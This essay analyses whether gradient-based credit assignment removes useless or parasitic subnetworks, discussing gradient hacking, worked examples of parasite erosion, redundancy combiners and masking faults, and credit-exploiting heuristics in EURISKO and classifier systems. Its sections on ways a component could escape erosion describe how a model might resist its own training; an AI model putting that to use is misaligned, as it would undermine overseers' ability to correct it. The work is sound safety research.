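# Whole-network credit assignment as an obstacle to free-riding subnetworks

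## The argument, and what it would mean for part of a network to free-ride

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets their values. The usual procedure calculates how the network's error depends on each number, then changes them all in the same step. This calculation is a form of credit assignment, which means finding how much each part of a system is responsible for its success or failure. Because credit assignment here covers the whole network, some writers on AI safety have concluded that no part of a network can exploit the rest for long, since training would identify the part causing the harm and gradually remove it.

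How far that reasoning applies affects what we can conclude about the contents of a trained network. If training removes everything that doesn't help with the task, then the whole network serves the task, and understanding the task explains much of the network. But the network may also contain much that the task doesn't explain if training removes only what harms performance.

### How training changes a network

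A standard exercise for a network is to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network has to turn them into a single number, close to 0 for a dog and close to 1 for a cat. Its computation depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The training loss measures the network's error on its training data, for instance as the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss.

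Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, compares the procedure to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with the help of a ball. One puts the ball down, lets it roll a little, stops it, and repeats. The height of the ground stands for the loss and the ball's position for the current setting of the parameters. The gradient is the list of slopes under the ball, one for each parameter, saying how the loss would change if one nudged that parameter. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its own slope:

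$$\theta_i \to \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one parameter, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. When the step is small, the loss afterwards is approximately

$$L_{\text{new}} \approx L_{\text{old}} - \eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Squares are never negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss unless every slope is already zero. The sum has one term for each parameter, and a parameter whose slope is zero doesn't move or contribute to the improvement. The procedure stops when all the slopes are close to zero. As Hanada points out, this may be at a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points but higher than it is somewhere else.

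In practice, computing the loss on all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so each update normally uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples, to estimate the true gradient. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not that reduces the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network.

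### The worry that the argument answers

*Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines such elements as genetic segments that can enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even when they have no effect on the organism or harm it. An early example was the B chromosomes of plants, extra chromosomes that the plant does not need to live or reproduce. The botanist Gunnar Östergren wrote in 1945 that they "need only be useful to themselves". *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes selfish elements as widespread across the tree of life.

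Like a genome shaped by natural selection, a trained network is the product of a long process of optimisation, which raises the question of whether it too could contain parts that serve their own persistence instead of the task. Most of the discussion has concerned an extreme version of this idea, called gradient hacking. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay by Beren Millidge published by the AI company Conjecture, describes a gradient hacker as a malign subnetwork that steers its host network's updates away from lower loss and towards an objective of its own. Richard Ngo's *Gradient hacking* (2022) defines it as a model influencing the path of its training by using knowledge about its possible training trajectories that the training algorithm does not take into account.

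Free-riding requires much less than gradient hacking. A B chromosome persists without any knowledge of cell division, and a component of a network could likewise persist without representing anything about training. A proof that no component that hurts performance survives training would also rule out any gradient hacker that has to perform badly in order to steer. The component would have to disappear quickly, though, because Ngo's definition includes influence that washes out in the long run. But we could infer little about free riders from the absence of gradient hackers.

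That absence only means that no one has found one. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarizes the research group's long discussion about building a gradient hacker by hand in a real model, which produced no good example and no proof that there are none. Millidge also spent some time trying to construct small ones and failed, though he warns in the Conjecture essay that this may reflect his own lack of ingenuity more than the difficulty of the problem.

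### What would count as a free rider

A component, or subnetwork, is a set of parameters that together carry out an identifiable computation. It can also be a direction in parameter space, which is a change to many parameters at once in fixed proportions. The definition has to include directions because one weight can take part in several computations, and a direction may separate those computations when no list of weights can.

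A free rider is a component that persists through training without helping to lower the training loss. A parasite is a component whose presence raises the loss. One way to test for a parasite is to delete the component, hold everything else fixed and measure the loss again. If the loss falls, the component was a parasite. If the loss doesn't change, the component was useless, and if it also persists through training, it is a harmless free rider. Deletion shows the effect of removing a component entirely, whereas the slope of the loss with respect to the component's strength shows the effect of weakening it very slightly. The two can disagree, because deleting a component might lower the loss even though weakening it slightly raises the loss.

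A hitchhiker is a useless or harmful component that persists because the available changes that weaken it also damage useful computation. The term comes from population genetics. When selection spreads a favourable mutation through a population, neutral variants linked to it on the chromosome also change in frequency. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh named this process genetic hitchhiking, according to *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*. Harmful variants can spread the same way. In *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, Chun and Fay (2011) found that regions of the human genome with signs of recent hitchhiking had fewer neutral variants than other regions but a similar number of harmful ones. They infer that positive selection eliminates some harmful variants and makes others more common. In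 a network, shared parameters would link the hitchhiker to useful computation.

It is less clear what a component could gain by free-riding. A gene that spreads leaves more copies of itself, but weights do not reproduce, and in ordinary training the designers fix their number before the run begins. "Benefit" could still mean persistence, where the computation is still there when training ends, or influence, where the component comes to have a larger effect on the network's output. Either can occur without the other. A component that responds only to inputs absent from the training data could last through the whole run without affecting any training answer, while another might gain influence for a thousand steps and then disappear. Neither case involves an aim. Saying that a component serves its own persistence is shorthand, like "selfish" in genetics, for the fact that training did not remove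 it.

### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The training loss depends on the component.
2. Backpropagation measures that dependence for every parameter in the component.
3. Each update moves the parameters toward lower loss.
4. Therefore training erodes a component that does not pay its way.

Erosion here means the gradual weakening of a component by successive updates.

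Millidge's essay is the fullest informal statement of this reasoning. He bases it on five properties of gradient descent. The first is that it adjusts everything simultaneously, so a harmful circuit cannot shield its internal workings, its inputs or its connections to the rest of the network. He makes the first premise a condition: the component must be "differentiably connected" to the network, meaning that an unbroken chain of smooth calculations leads from its parameters to the loss. If this condition holds, he thinks a gradient hacker probably could not form, or last for any appreciable time, under an ideal form of gradient descent.

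The Conjecture essay limits its claim to supervised training on examples drawn independently from a fixed source, where the network's outputs cannot affect the data it is later trained on. The claim also concerns an idealised algorithm, and Millidge lists several ways in which practical training falls short of it.

The blog post *No, really, it predicts next tokens* states the conclusion more broadly, for language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It says that every part of such a model "has been relentlessly optimized to contribute to this task". Its author, who disclaims any expertise in the field, infers that such a model is unlikely to contain an inner optimiser that pulls its output away from prediction. The inference covers only models that learn offline, from existing data, through one optimisation process acting on the whole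 model. The author is less confident about systems that learn by interacting with the world, or whose parts are optimised by separate processes.

These two formulations differ. Millidge's central case is a circuit that produces bad behaviour and so raises the loss. The blog post refers to every part contributing, but a part can fail to contribute without doing harm.

### Harmful components and useless ones

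The phrase "does not pay its way" in the fourth line obscures the gap in the argument. A firm must still pay an employee who does nothing, but an idle weight has no equivalent expense. An ordinary network performs the same multiplications whatever values its weights have, and the training loss measures errors without penalizing parameters that do nothing. A component can therefore contribute nothing and incur no penalty. The first premise is then false of that component, so the rest of the argument does not apply to it.

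A two-parameter example makes this concrete. Let $u$ stand for the useful part of a network and $v$ for the strength of a doubtful component, and let the loss be

$$L = (u-3)^2 + c\,v^2$$

where $c$ is the cost the component imposes. Start at $u = 0$ and $v = 7$ with a learning rate of 0.1. If $c = 0.5$, the slope for $v$ equals $v$ itself, so each update removes a tenth of it: 7, then 6.3, then 5.67, and after fifty steps about 0.04. The component is a parasite and training erodes it, just as the argument predicts. If $c = 0$, the slope for $v$ is zero at every step. After fifty steps, or fifty million, $u$ has settled at 3 and $v$ is still 7.

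Weight decay would change the second case. A rule that shrinks every weight by one per cent per step would take $v$ from 7 to about 4.2 in fifty steps and to about 0.05 in five hundred. But this pressure applies to useful and useless weights alike, and it comes from an additional rule that is not part of credit assignment or any of the three premises.

So the premises support the claim that training tends to remove what raises the loss, but not the claim that it removes what is merely useless. People who say that every part of a network must be useful are claiming more than the argument supports.

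Even the first claim is only about pressure, because gradient descent stops at a local minimum whether or not a better network, without the parasite, exists elsewhere. The third premise also doesn't determine where in the network the improvement will take place. The loss can fall because the component weakens, or through compensation, in which the rest of the network adjusts to cancel the harm and the component stays in place.

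This leaves three ways a component might escape. It might have no gradient, because small changes to it don't affect the training loss. Its gradient might be so weak, rare or noisy that training ends before the component has eroded much. Millidge concedes this possibility when he writes that a gradient hacker in a very flat region could last for an entire run. Or the component might be so entangled with useful computation that every available change that weakens it does more harm than good.

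## How backpropagation traces loss to a component and weakens it

The argument's second premise is that backpropagation measures how the loss depends on every parameter. Its third is that each update moves the parameters toward lower loss. A reader can check both by hand on a network with three weights, one that does useful work and two that form a parasite.

The network receives two numbers, $x$ and $z$, and its task is to return $x$. It computes

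$$y = w x + v h z$$

The weight $w$ does the useful work and is exactly right at $w = 1$. The term $vhz$ is the parasite: $h$ scales $z$ on its way in, and $v$ scales the result on its way to the output, although $z$ has nothing to do with the correct answer. Let $x$ and $z$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is then $(w-1)x + vhz$. If the loss is half the average squared error, the cross term between $x$ and $z$ averages to zero, which leaves

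$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(vh)^2$$

Training starts at $w = 1$, $v = 0.5$ and $h = 0.4$. The useful part is already perfect, the parasite adds $0.2z$ to every answer, and the loss is 0.02. Deleting the parasite would bring the loss to zero.

### The forward and backward passes

For a single training example with $x = 0.5$ and $z = 2$, the forward pass computes the network's answer one simple operation at a time and stores each intermediate result. The backward pass then starts from the loss and goes through the same operations in reverse, computing how much the loss would change per unit of change in each result.

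| Quantity | Value in the forward pass | Slope of the loss in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| $a = hz$ | 0.8 | $0.4 \times v = 0.2$ |
| $b = va$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $c = wx$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $y = b + c$ | 0.9 | $y - x = 0.4$ |
| loss $= \frac{1}{2}(y-x)^2$ | 0.08 | 1 |

The last column is calculated with the chain rule of calculus. If a small change in one quantity changes a second by three times as much, and a change in the second changes a third by twice as much, then the first affects the third sixfold. Here, a small change in $h$ changes $a$ by $z = 2$ times as much, a change in $a$ changes $y$ by $v = 0.5$ times as much, and a change in $y$ changes the loss by 0.4 times as much. The slope for $h$ is therefore $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. Likewise, the slope for $v$ is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, and the slope for $w$ is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

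All three calculations contain the same factor of 0.4, the slope at the output, which the backward pass computes only once. If a thousand weights fed into $a$, they would all share the slope of 0.2 at $a$. At each operation, the backward pass uses only the stored forward values and the slope already computed for the operation's result, so a single backward pass gives the slope for every parameter.

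In larger networks a quantity can affect the output by several routes, and its slope is the sum of their contributions. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of $\ln(x_1) + x_1x_2 - \sin(x_2)$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. Here $x_2$ acts through the product, which contributes 2, and through the sine, which contributes about $-0.28$, so its slope is about 1.72. More generally, *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape* (Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann, 2015) states that in networks with a single output, a unit's error signal is the error at the output multiplied by the unit's total influence, which is a sum over all the paths from the unit to the output. Any smooth connection through which a parasite disturbs the output therefore also contributes to the parasite's slope. Contributions along different paths can cancel, but only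 to the extent that the small disturbances they describe cancel too.

Backpropagation takes far fewer operations than finding each slope by nudging its parameter and running the network again, which would require about a billion runs per update for a network with a billion parameters. Baydin and colleagues report that backpropagation computes the whole gradient with less than six times as many operations as the function itself, and typically two to three times as many. In their test on a physics formula with 50 variables, it took about twice as long as evaluating the formula once, whereas nudging took almost 29 times as long. A textbook, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), puts the usual multiple at four to five. It also notes the drawback that the computer has to keep the forward values in memory until the backward pass has used them.

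In the single example above, the useful weight $w$ had a slope of 0.2 although its value was already perfect. That slope came from the parasite, since the error of 0.4 was entirely the parasite's doing and $w$ could have reduced it on this occasion by shrinking. Now take a second example with $x = -0.5$ and $z = 2$. The error is 0.4 again and the slopes for $v$ and $h$ are unchanged, but the slope for $w$ is now $-0.2$. Across the two examples the slopes for $w$ cancel and those for the parasite don't. Averaged over all the data, the slopes are

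$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = w - 1 = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = v h^2 = 0.08, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = v^2 h = 0.10$$

So credit assignment singles out the parasite only on average. An update from a small minibatch would also shift $w$ slightly, in a direction that depends on which examples the minibatch contains.

### One step, and what the slopes leave out

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on the averaged loss lowers $v$ from 0.5 to 0.492 and $h$ from 0.4 to 0.390, while the weight $w$ stays at 1. The loss falls from 0.02 to about 0.0184. The step weakens both links of the parasite and leaves the useful computation unchanged, as predicted.

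The slope of 0.08 for $v$ describes how the loss changes when only $v$ moves, but the update moves all the weights. Gradient descent in effect adds up the separate effects as if they did not interact. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a flat, tilted surface near the current point. In the example, it predicts that the loss will fall by 0.00164. Moving $v$ alone would lower the loss by 0.00063 and moving $h$ alone by 0.00099, for a total of 0.00162. Moving both actually lowers it by 0.00159. Part of the shortfall from the prediction comes from curvature, since each slope shrinks as its weight moves, and part comes from interaction, since a change in $v$ matters less once $h$ has fallen.

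These corrections are tiny here because the step is small. They grow with the square of the learning rate, while the predicted gain grows only in proportion to it. At an absurdly high learning rate of 12, the same slopes would carry $v$ to $-0.46$ and $h$ to $-0.8$. The two minus signs cancel in the product, so the parasite would end up stronger, at 0.368, and the loss would more than triple to about 0.068. The Conjecture essay calls gradient descent "infinitesimal" in this sense. The slopes are computed at the current weights, so they are the same for any step size and give no information about the loss farther away.

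The slopes can also miss an effect that requires changing two weights at once. Suppose $v$ and $h$ were both zero and $z$ were useful. Raising either weight alone would do nothing, because the other would still block the signal, so both slopes would be zero even though raising the two together would help. The slope for each weight has the other weight as a factor, so the pressure on each of a parasite's two weights weakens as the other shrinks.

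### The course of erosion

To follow the erosion over many steps, it helps to imagine the steps becoming infinitely small, and to measure time $t$ as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Ten steps at a rate of 0.1 then make one unit of time. The parasite's two links obey

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -v h^2, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -v^2 h$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2v$ and the second by $2h$ gives the same right-hand side, $-2v^2h^2$. So $v^2$ and $h^2$ fall at exactly the same rate, and the difference between them never changes:

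$$v^2 - h^2 = \text{constant}$$

The difference $v^2 - h^2$ starts at $0.25 - 0.16 = 0.09$ and stays constant, so the weaker link, $h$, tends to zero and $v$ tends to 0.3. After ten units of time $h$ is about 0.10 and $v$ about 0.32. After fifty units $h$ is below 0.003 and $v$ has settled at 0.30. Training has disabled the parasite by removing one link, while the other keeps 60% of its initial strength.

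Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analyse the same pair of equations in the more general case where the product of the two weights should approach some value $s$, which is 0 for the parasite. They trace the constant difference to a symmetry: multiplying one weight by any factor and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. The loss is flat along such a change, so the gradient never moves the weights that way.

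*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that the result for two weights also holds for every hidden neuron in a fully connected network with linear or ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For each neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant under idealised, continuous-time gradient descent. If the two sums differ at the start, this training can never reduce all of the neuron's weights to zero, however much harm the neuron does. For networks made only of linear layers, the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives a stronger version that holds for whole matrices of weights.

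The exact law that $v^2 - h^2$ stays fixed holds for plain gradient descent with small steps, and real training departs from this. Each finite step in the example multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta^2 (vh)^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1 the total effect is very small, and $v$ ends near 0.299 instead of 0.300. Many training runs also use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) derives conserved quantities for linear networks under momentum, and these depend on the speeds of the weights as well as their values, so $v^2 - h^2$ need not stay fixed.

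Once $h$ has reached zero, the remaining link $v$ has no slope, and only something like weight decay would shrink it further. It does no harm in that state, but it is a usable half of a component. If the training data later changed so that $z$ became useful, $h$ would have a slope straight away, because $v$ would carry its effect to the output. If both links had gone to zero, neither would have a slope, and some random disturbance would have to move them away from zero.

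The speed of erosion depends on the same difference. Write $p = vh$ for the parasite's contribution. From the two equations above,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -p\,(v^2 + h^2)$$

If the links are equal, $v^2 + h^2$ is simply $2p$, and the solution is

$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 + 2 p_0 t}$$

where $p_0$ is the contribution at the start. The time needed to halve the contribution doubles with every halving. With unequal links the erosion slows too, but only up to a point, because $v^2 + h^2$ can't fall below 0.09. The table gives the number of steps at a learning rate of 0.1 for two parasites that both start at 0.2.

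| Contribution falls | Equal links (both 0.447) | Unequal links (0.5 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.2 to 0.1 | 25 steps | 24 steps |
| from 0.1 to 0.05 | 50 steps | 41 steps |
| from 0.05 to 0.025 | 100 steps | 60 steps |
| from 0.025 to 0.0125 | 200 steps | 71 steps |

From then on, the unequal parasite's strength halves about every 77 steps. It falls to 1% of its original strength in about 400 steps, whereas the equal one takes about 2,475. The equal case may be more realistic. Du and colleagues point out that common ways of setting the initial weights make the differences between layers small, and the conservation law then keeps them small.

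Useful components don't slow down this way at the end. When the product of two equal links should be $s$, its equation becomes $dp/dt = 2p(s-p)$, which Saxe and colleagues solve exactly. Near the target, the remaining gap closes by a constant fraction per unit of time, and they find that the time needed to learn a relationship is roughly proportional to $1/s$. At $s = 0$, that formula gives no finite time. Gradient descent therefore finishes building a strong useful component much faster than it finishes removing a parasite with balanced links.

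The loss depends on the square of $p$, so a parasite at one per cent of its original strength causes one ten-thousandth of the original harm. The long tail of the decay therefore has a negligible effect on performance. It matters more when checking whether the component is still there, since a weak copy of the computation can remain for as long as the run lasts.

### What the example assumes

The example favours the argument, partly because the parasite's effect is fully visible in the training loss. The value of $z$ varies across the examples, and each variation disturbs the answer. In general, the slopes for $v$ and $h$ are proportional to the average of $z^2$ over the training data. If $z$ were always zero there, both slopes would be zero and the parasite would not change.

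Nothing else in the network can cancel the parasite, either. The only other term is $wx$, and since $x$ and $z$ are independent, no choice of $w$ can offset the disturbance on average. In a larger network, as the Conjecture essay notes, gradient descent would also change the part of the network that a harmful circuit disturbs. This example has no such adjustable part, so gradient descent can reduce the disturbance only by changing the parasite's own two links. If the network had a second route from $z$ to the output, that route could offset the disturbance and lower the loss, and the parasite would then weaken less.

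The weights $v$ and $h$ are also used only by the parasite. If either also carried a useful signal, its slope would be the sum of a harmful and a useful contribution, which could have either sign. Finally, the example has no barrier, so from any starting values of $v$ and $h$, small enough downhill steps lead to a product of zero without ever raising the loss.

### What exact slopes add over cruder signals

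A network can also learn from a much poorer credit signal, in which every weight receives the same single score. In weight perturbation, the training procedure nudges all the weights randomly at once and measures the change in the loss. If the loss went down, it moves the weights in the direction of their nudges, and if the loss went up, it moves them in the opposite direction.

Suppose the random nudges in the three-weight network are $+0.01$ for $w$, $-0.01$ for $v$ and $+0.01$ for $h$. The loss rises by about 0.00023, so the rule moves all three weights against their nudges. With typical settings (nudges with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1), $h$ falls to 0.3977, $v$ rises to 0.5023, and $w$ falls to 0.9977. These updates still lower the loss by about 0.00004, because the fall in $h$ outweighs the other two changes. But they strengthen one link of the parasite and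 move the useful weight away from its correct value. Backpropagation from the same starting point weakened both links, left $w$ unchanged, and lowered the loss about forty times as much.

Over many random nudges these mistakes average out, and for very small nudges the average equals the true gradient. The trouble is the noise. If $g_i$ is the true slope for one weight and $|g|^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes over the whole network, a single perturbation with normally distributed nudges gives an estimate of $g_i$ with variance

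$$|g|^2 + g_i^2$$

For $v$ in the example, this gives a typical error of 0.15 in a slope of 0.08. Every other weight in the network adds to the first term. With a million weights whose slopes are of similar size, it takes about a million perturbations to reduce the noise in one slope to the size of the slope. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) likewise finds that the time to estimate a gradient this way grows linearly with the number of quantities perturbed. A parasite whose slope is small compared with the rest of the network's would be hard to detect, because most of the change in the score would come from other weights.

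*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) compares weight perturbation with backpropagation on recognising handwritten digits. After ten passes through the training data, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units reached 90.2 per cent accuracy with weight perturbation and 97.4 per cent with backpropagation, though the two runs used different batch sizes and learning rates. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1 per cent. The shallow network eventually reached about 97 per cent with weight perturbation, but this took some 450,000 updates on large batches, or 30,000 passes through the data at the smaller of the two batch sizes. Inoue is the sole author, reuses runs from his 2023 master's thesis, and estimates the final gap by eye from the curves. Still, the results suggest that the cruder signal mostly slows training, at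 least in a shallow network. Accuracy is an indirect measure of erosion, however, since a network can classify digits well while still containing some weak parasites.

Node perturbation is an intermediate method that nudges the inputs of units instead of individual weights, so there are far fewer quantities to test. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes an improved version that takes about as many arithmetic operations as backpropagation and needs no backward pass.

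Kickback, Balduzzi and colleagues' method, keeps the exact error at the output but counts only a unit's influence on the next layer. It matched backpropagation on two robotics datasets. Their proof that it lowers the error requires every unit's summed influence on the next layer to be positive. When this condition fails, Kickback can strengthen part of a parasite. Suppose the parasite has a third link $u$ just before the output, so that the harmful term becomes $uvhz$, and that $u$ is negative while $v$ and $h$ are positive. Kickback's signal for $h$ includes the effect of $v$ but omits $u$, so it has the wrong sign, and the update makes $h$ grow while $u$ and $v$ shrink. Backpropagation also multiplies by $u$ and weakens all three.

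Natural selection acting on random mutations gets an even cruder signal, because it works through the reproductive success of whole organisms. Backpropagation computes every weight's slope with the same precision, even when the slope is tiny, and adding more weights does not reduce that precision. The remaining noise comes from the choice of training examples.

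## Why protections that work against random mutation fail against gradients

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a harmful gene can survive if the rest of the genome is good enough. A computer search by random mutation has the same weakness. Suppose a network has a useful weight $w$, whose correct value is 1, and a parasite of strength $p$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}p^2$. At $w = 0$ and $p = 0.2$, the loss is 0.52. A mutation that raises $w$ to 0.1 and $p$ to 0.25 lowers the loss to about 0.436, so a search that keeps every improved variant also keeps the stronger parasite. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 also moves $w$ to 0.1, but it reduces $p$ to 0.18.

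The Conjecture essay classes genetic algorithms, which search by mutation and selection, as weaker optimisers that need only find some change that lowers the loss. Such methods allow what Millidge calls trade between subnetworks, where one part gets worse while another improves by more. He expects that gradient hackers would show up much more clearly in networks trained this way.

### Genes with their own route to the next generation

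Some genes increase their own chance of being inherited, rather than merely surviving alongside useful genes. In meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, each of a parent's two versions of a gene normally has an even chance of entering each egg or sperm. Meiotic drive is a bias in this process that favours one version. The t haplotype of mice, for example, is a block of linked genes that poisons sperm lacking the block and protects sperm that carry it.

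A driving gene can spread while it harms its carriers. Suppose an ordinary mouse has ten offspring and a carrier has only eight, but 90 per cent of the carrier's offspring inherit the driver. The driver passes to 7.2 offspring on average, whereas an ordinary gene in an ordinary mouse passes to five. While the driver is rare, it therefore becomes 44 per cent more common in each generation.

Recombination, the shuffling of genes between paired chromosomes, normally breaks up such groups of genes. It places each gene in many different genomes, so selection can act on it separately from its neighbours. The t haplotype lies in an inverted stretch of chromosome, which keeps recombination from separating its genes. Training has no direct equivalent of recombination, but one is less necessary because backpropagation computes a separate derivative for each weight.

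Training also has no equivalent of meiosis. Weights do not reproduce, so each one carries over exactly once from one update to the next and cannot leave extra copies at the expense of its neighbours.

### Learning systems whose parts exploited the credit scheme

Artificial systems can have parasites too if their credit scheme allows it. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, learned partly by rewriting its own heuristics, or rules of thumb, each of which had a numerical worth. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum, and Lenat could not at first understand why. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

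Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, interpret the incident as the evolution of a parasite, a system that consumes resources and returns nothing of value. In their retelling, the heuristic claimed credit for other heuristics, not for conjectures. Because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, they could also have altered any safeguard written there. Lenat therefore moved a little code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify. Miller and Drexler object that this works only if everything that assigns worth is on the protected level, where the program can no longer improve it. Banning self-reward would not be enough either, since heuristics could still reward each other. They propose a currency that no heuristic can create, so that a group whose members only pay one another eventually goes broke.

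The classifier systems of John Holland, the inventor of the genetic algorithm, had a different weakness. These systems are populations of if-then rules that bid for the right to act. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* explains that the winners' bids go into a "bucket", which the winners of the previous step share equally. If two rules acted at one step and the bucket at the next step holds 10, each receives 5, even if one of them got in the way. If that rule had bid 2, it would make a profit of 3.

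Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, argue that under shared reward any rule can profit by being active when payment arrives, even if its action harms the system. They give this as a reason Holland's classifier systems never learned to chain rules together to solve interesting problems. Their own system, Hayek, follows Miller and Drexler's principles. Small programs bid for sole control of the problem, and the winner pays the previous owner, acts, and collects both any reward and the next winner's bid. Hayek learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. When Baum and Durdanovic chose winners by a lottery weighted by their bids, Hayek never solved problems with more than six blocks. When they let money enter the system by other routes, the programs exploited those routes instead of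 solving the problems. These results support the diagnosis, but the evidence about classifier systems is indirect because the experiments were on Hayek. A later project, *Economy of Minds*, extends the scheme to agents made from prompted language models.

EURISKO assigned credit using a written record that its heuristics could edit, and classifier systems assigned it partly to rules that were merely active when the system succeeded. Backpropagation assigns credit using gradients, which come from software that the network does not control. A component that is active for every correct answer gets no credit if small changes to it would not affect the loss.

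Hayek charged each program a small tax for every instruction it executed and deleted programs whose wealth fell below their starting capital, so a program that ran without earning anything would eventually disappear. Plain gradient descent has no such charge, so it doesn't eliminate harmless free riders this way.

### Two identical modules and a combiner

A component might instead protect itself through redundancy. For example, two identical modules could feed a combiner that passes on their output when they agree but produces garbage when they differ. A large random mutation will almost never change both modules in the same way, so nearly every such mutation ruins the output, selection rejects it, and the modules keep their contents.

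Leo Gao proved, in the comments on EleutherAI's summary, that no reasonably smooth combiner can protect the modules from gradient descent in this way. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of the two modules and $C(a,b)$ the output of the combiner. For neither module to receive a gradient while they agree, both partial derivatives of $C$ (its slope when only $a$ moves, and its slope when only $b$ moves) must be zero wherever $a = b$. Now let $g(x) = C(x,x)$ be the output when both modules give the value $x$. By the chain rule,

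$$g'(x) = \frac{\partial C}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial b} = 0 + 0 = 0$$

A function whose slope is zero everywhere is constant, so the combiner's output is the same whatever value the modules agree on. The modules therefore cannot affect the rest of the network as long as they agree.

A concrete combiner shows what happens instead:

$$C(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2}\, e^{-100(a-b)^2}$$

When the modules agree, $C$ is their common value. Suppose both give 1, the correct output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, so the loss starts at 0.5. A mutation that raises $a$ alone by 0.3 multiplies the output by about 0.0001, and the loss rises to 2. But at $a = b = 1$, the slope of $C$ with respect to each module is one half. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves both to 1.05, and the loss falls to 0.451. The exponential penalty has no effect because the difference between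 the modules stays at zero.

Gao's proof assumes that $C$ is continuous everywhere and differentiable except at countably many points, which rules out a staircase function with flat steps and sudden jumps. The proof doesn't strictly cover $\min(a,b)$, which has a kink wherever $a = b$. In practice this makes little difference, because software normally gives the whole slope at a kink to one input or half to each, so at least one module still moves. The proof concerns protection at every value the modules might share. A combiner can have zero slopes at one particular value, but this protects the modules only if they already hold that value.

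The example also depends on exactly equal modules and small steps, and real training guarantees neither. Suppose $a$ starts 0.001 above $b$ and the learning rate is still 0.1. The penalty is so steep that the first step overshoots and leaves $a$ about 0.039 below $b$. The second step sends $a$ to about 1.85 and $b$ to 0.34. The output and both slopes are now practically zero, so training can't repair the damage through these modules. With a learning rate of 0.001, the difference shrinks by about 40 per cent in the first step, and the modules move up together. Both runs change the modules, but in the first the network does incur the penalty.

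### Two faults that mask each other

A participant in the same EleutherAI thread replied that redundancy needs no dedicated combiner. Suppose an animal classifier counts legs and estimates size, and each computation has a fault that alone spoils the answer on certain inputs. Repairing only one fault does not help, so the weights responsible for each have almost no gradient. Gao answered that when a differentiable function has zero slope with respect to each of two weights, changing both together has no effect either.

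Gao's answer is correct for infinitesimal changes, while the objection concerns finite ones. The simplest test is a network with output $y = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how well the two computations work and zero means complete failure. If the correct output is 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

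At $a = b = 0$ both slopes are zero, as they were for a parasite with both links at zero, so without noise the loss stays at 0.5. But the point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.490, while changing them to 0.1 and $-0.1$ raises it to 0.510.

Any disturbance that moves the two weights even slightly in the same direction grows. At a learning rate of 0.1 it grows by about 10 per cent per step, so weights that start at $a = b = 0.001$ both pass 0.9 after about 80 steps. A disturbance a thousand times smaller adds only about 70 steps. Exactly opposite disturbances shrink, but random noise rarely produces them. Two faults therefore protect each other poorly, at least on inputs that appear often in training.

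Faults protect each other better when there are more of them. With three factors, $y = abc$, all starting at 0.001, the slope for each factor depends on the product of the other two, and the same recovery takes about 10,000 steps. Deletion tests would also be misleading, because removing any one fault leaves the loss unchanged. Each fault therefore looks like a harmless free rider, although together they are a parasite. However, it is hard to see how gradient descent would create such an arrangement from working computations, since every small step towards the faults raises the loss. The faults would have to be present from the start, or arise while they did no harm.

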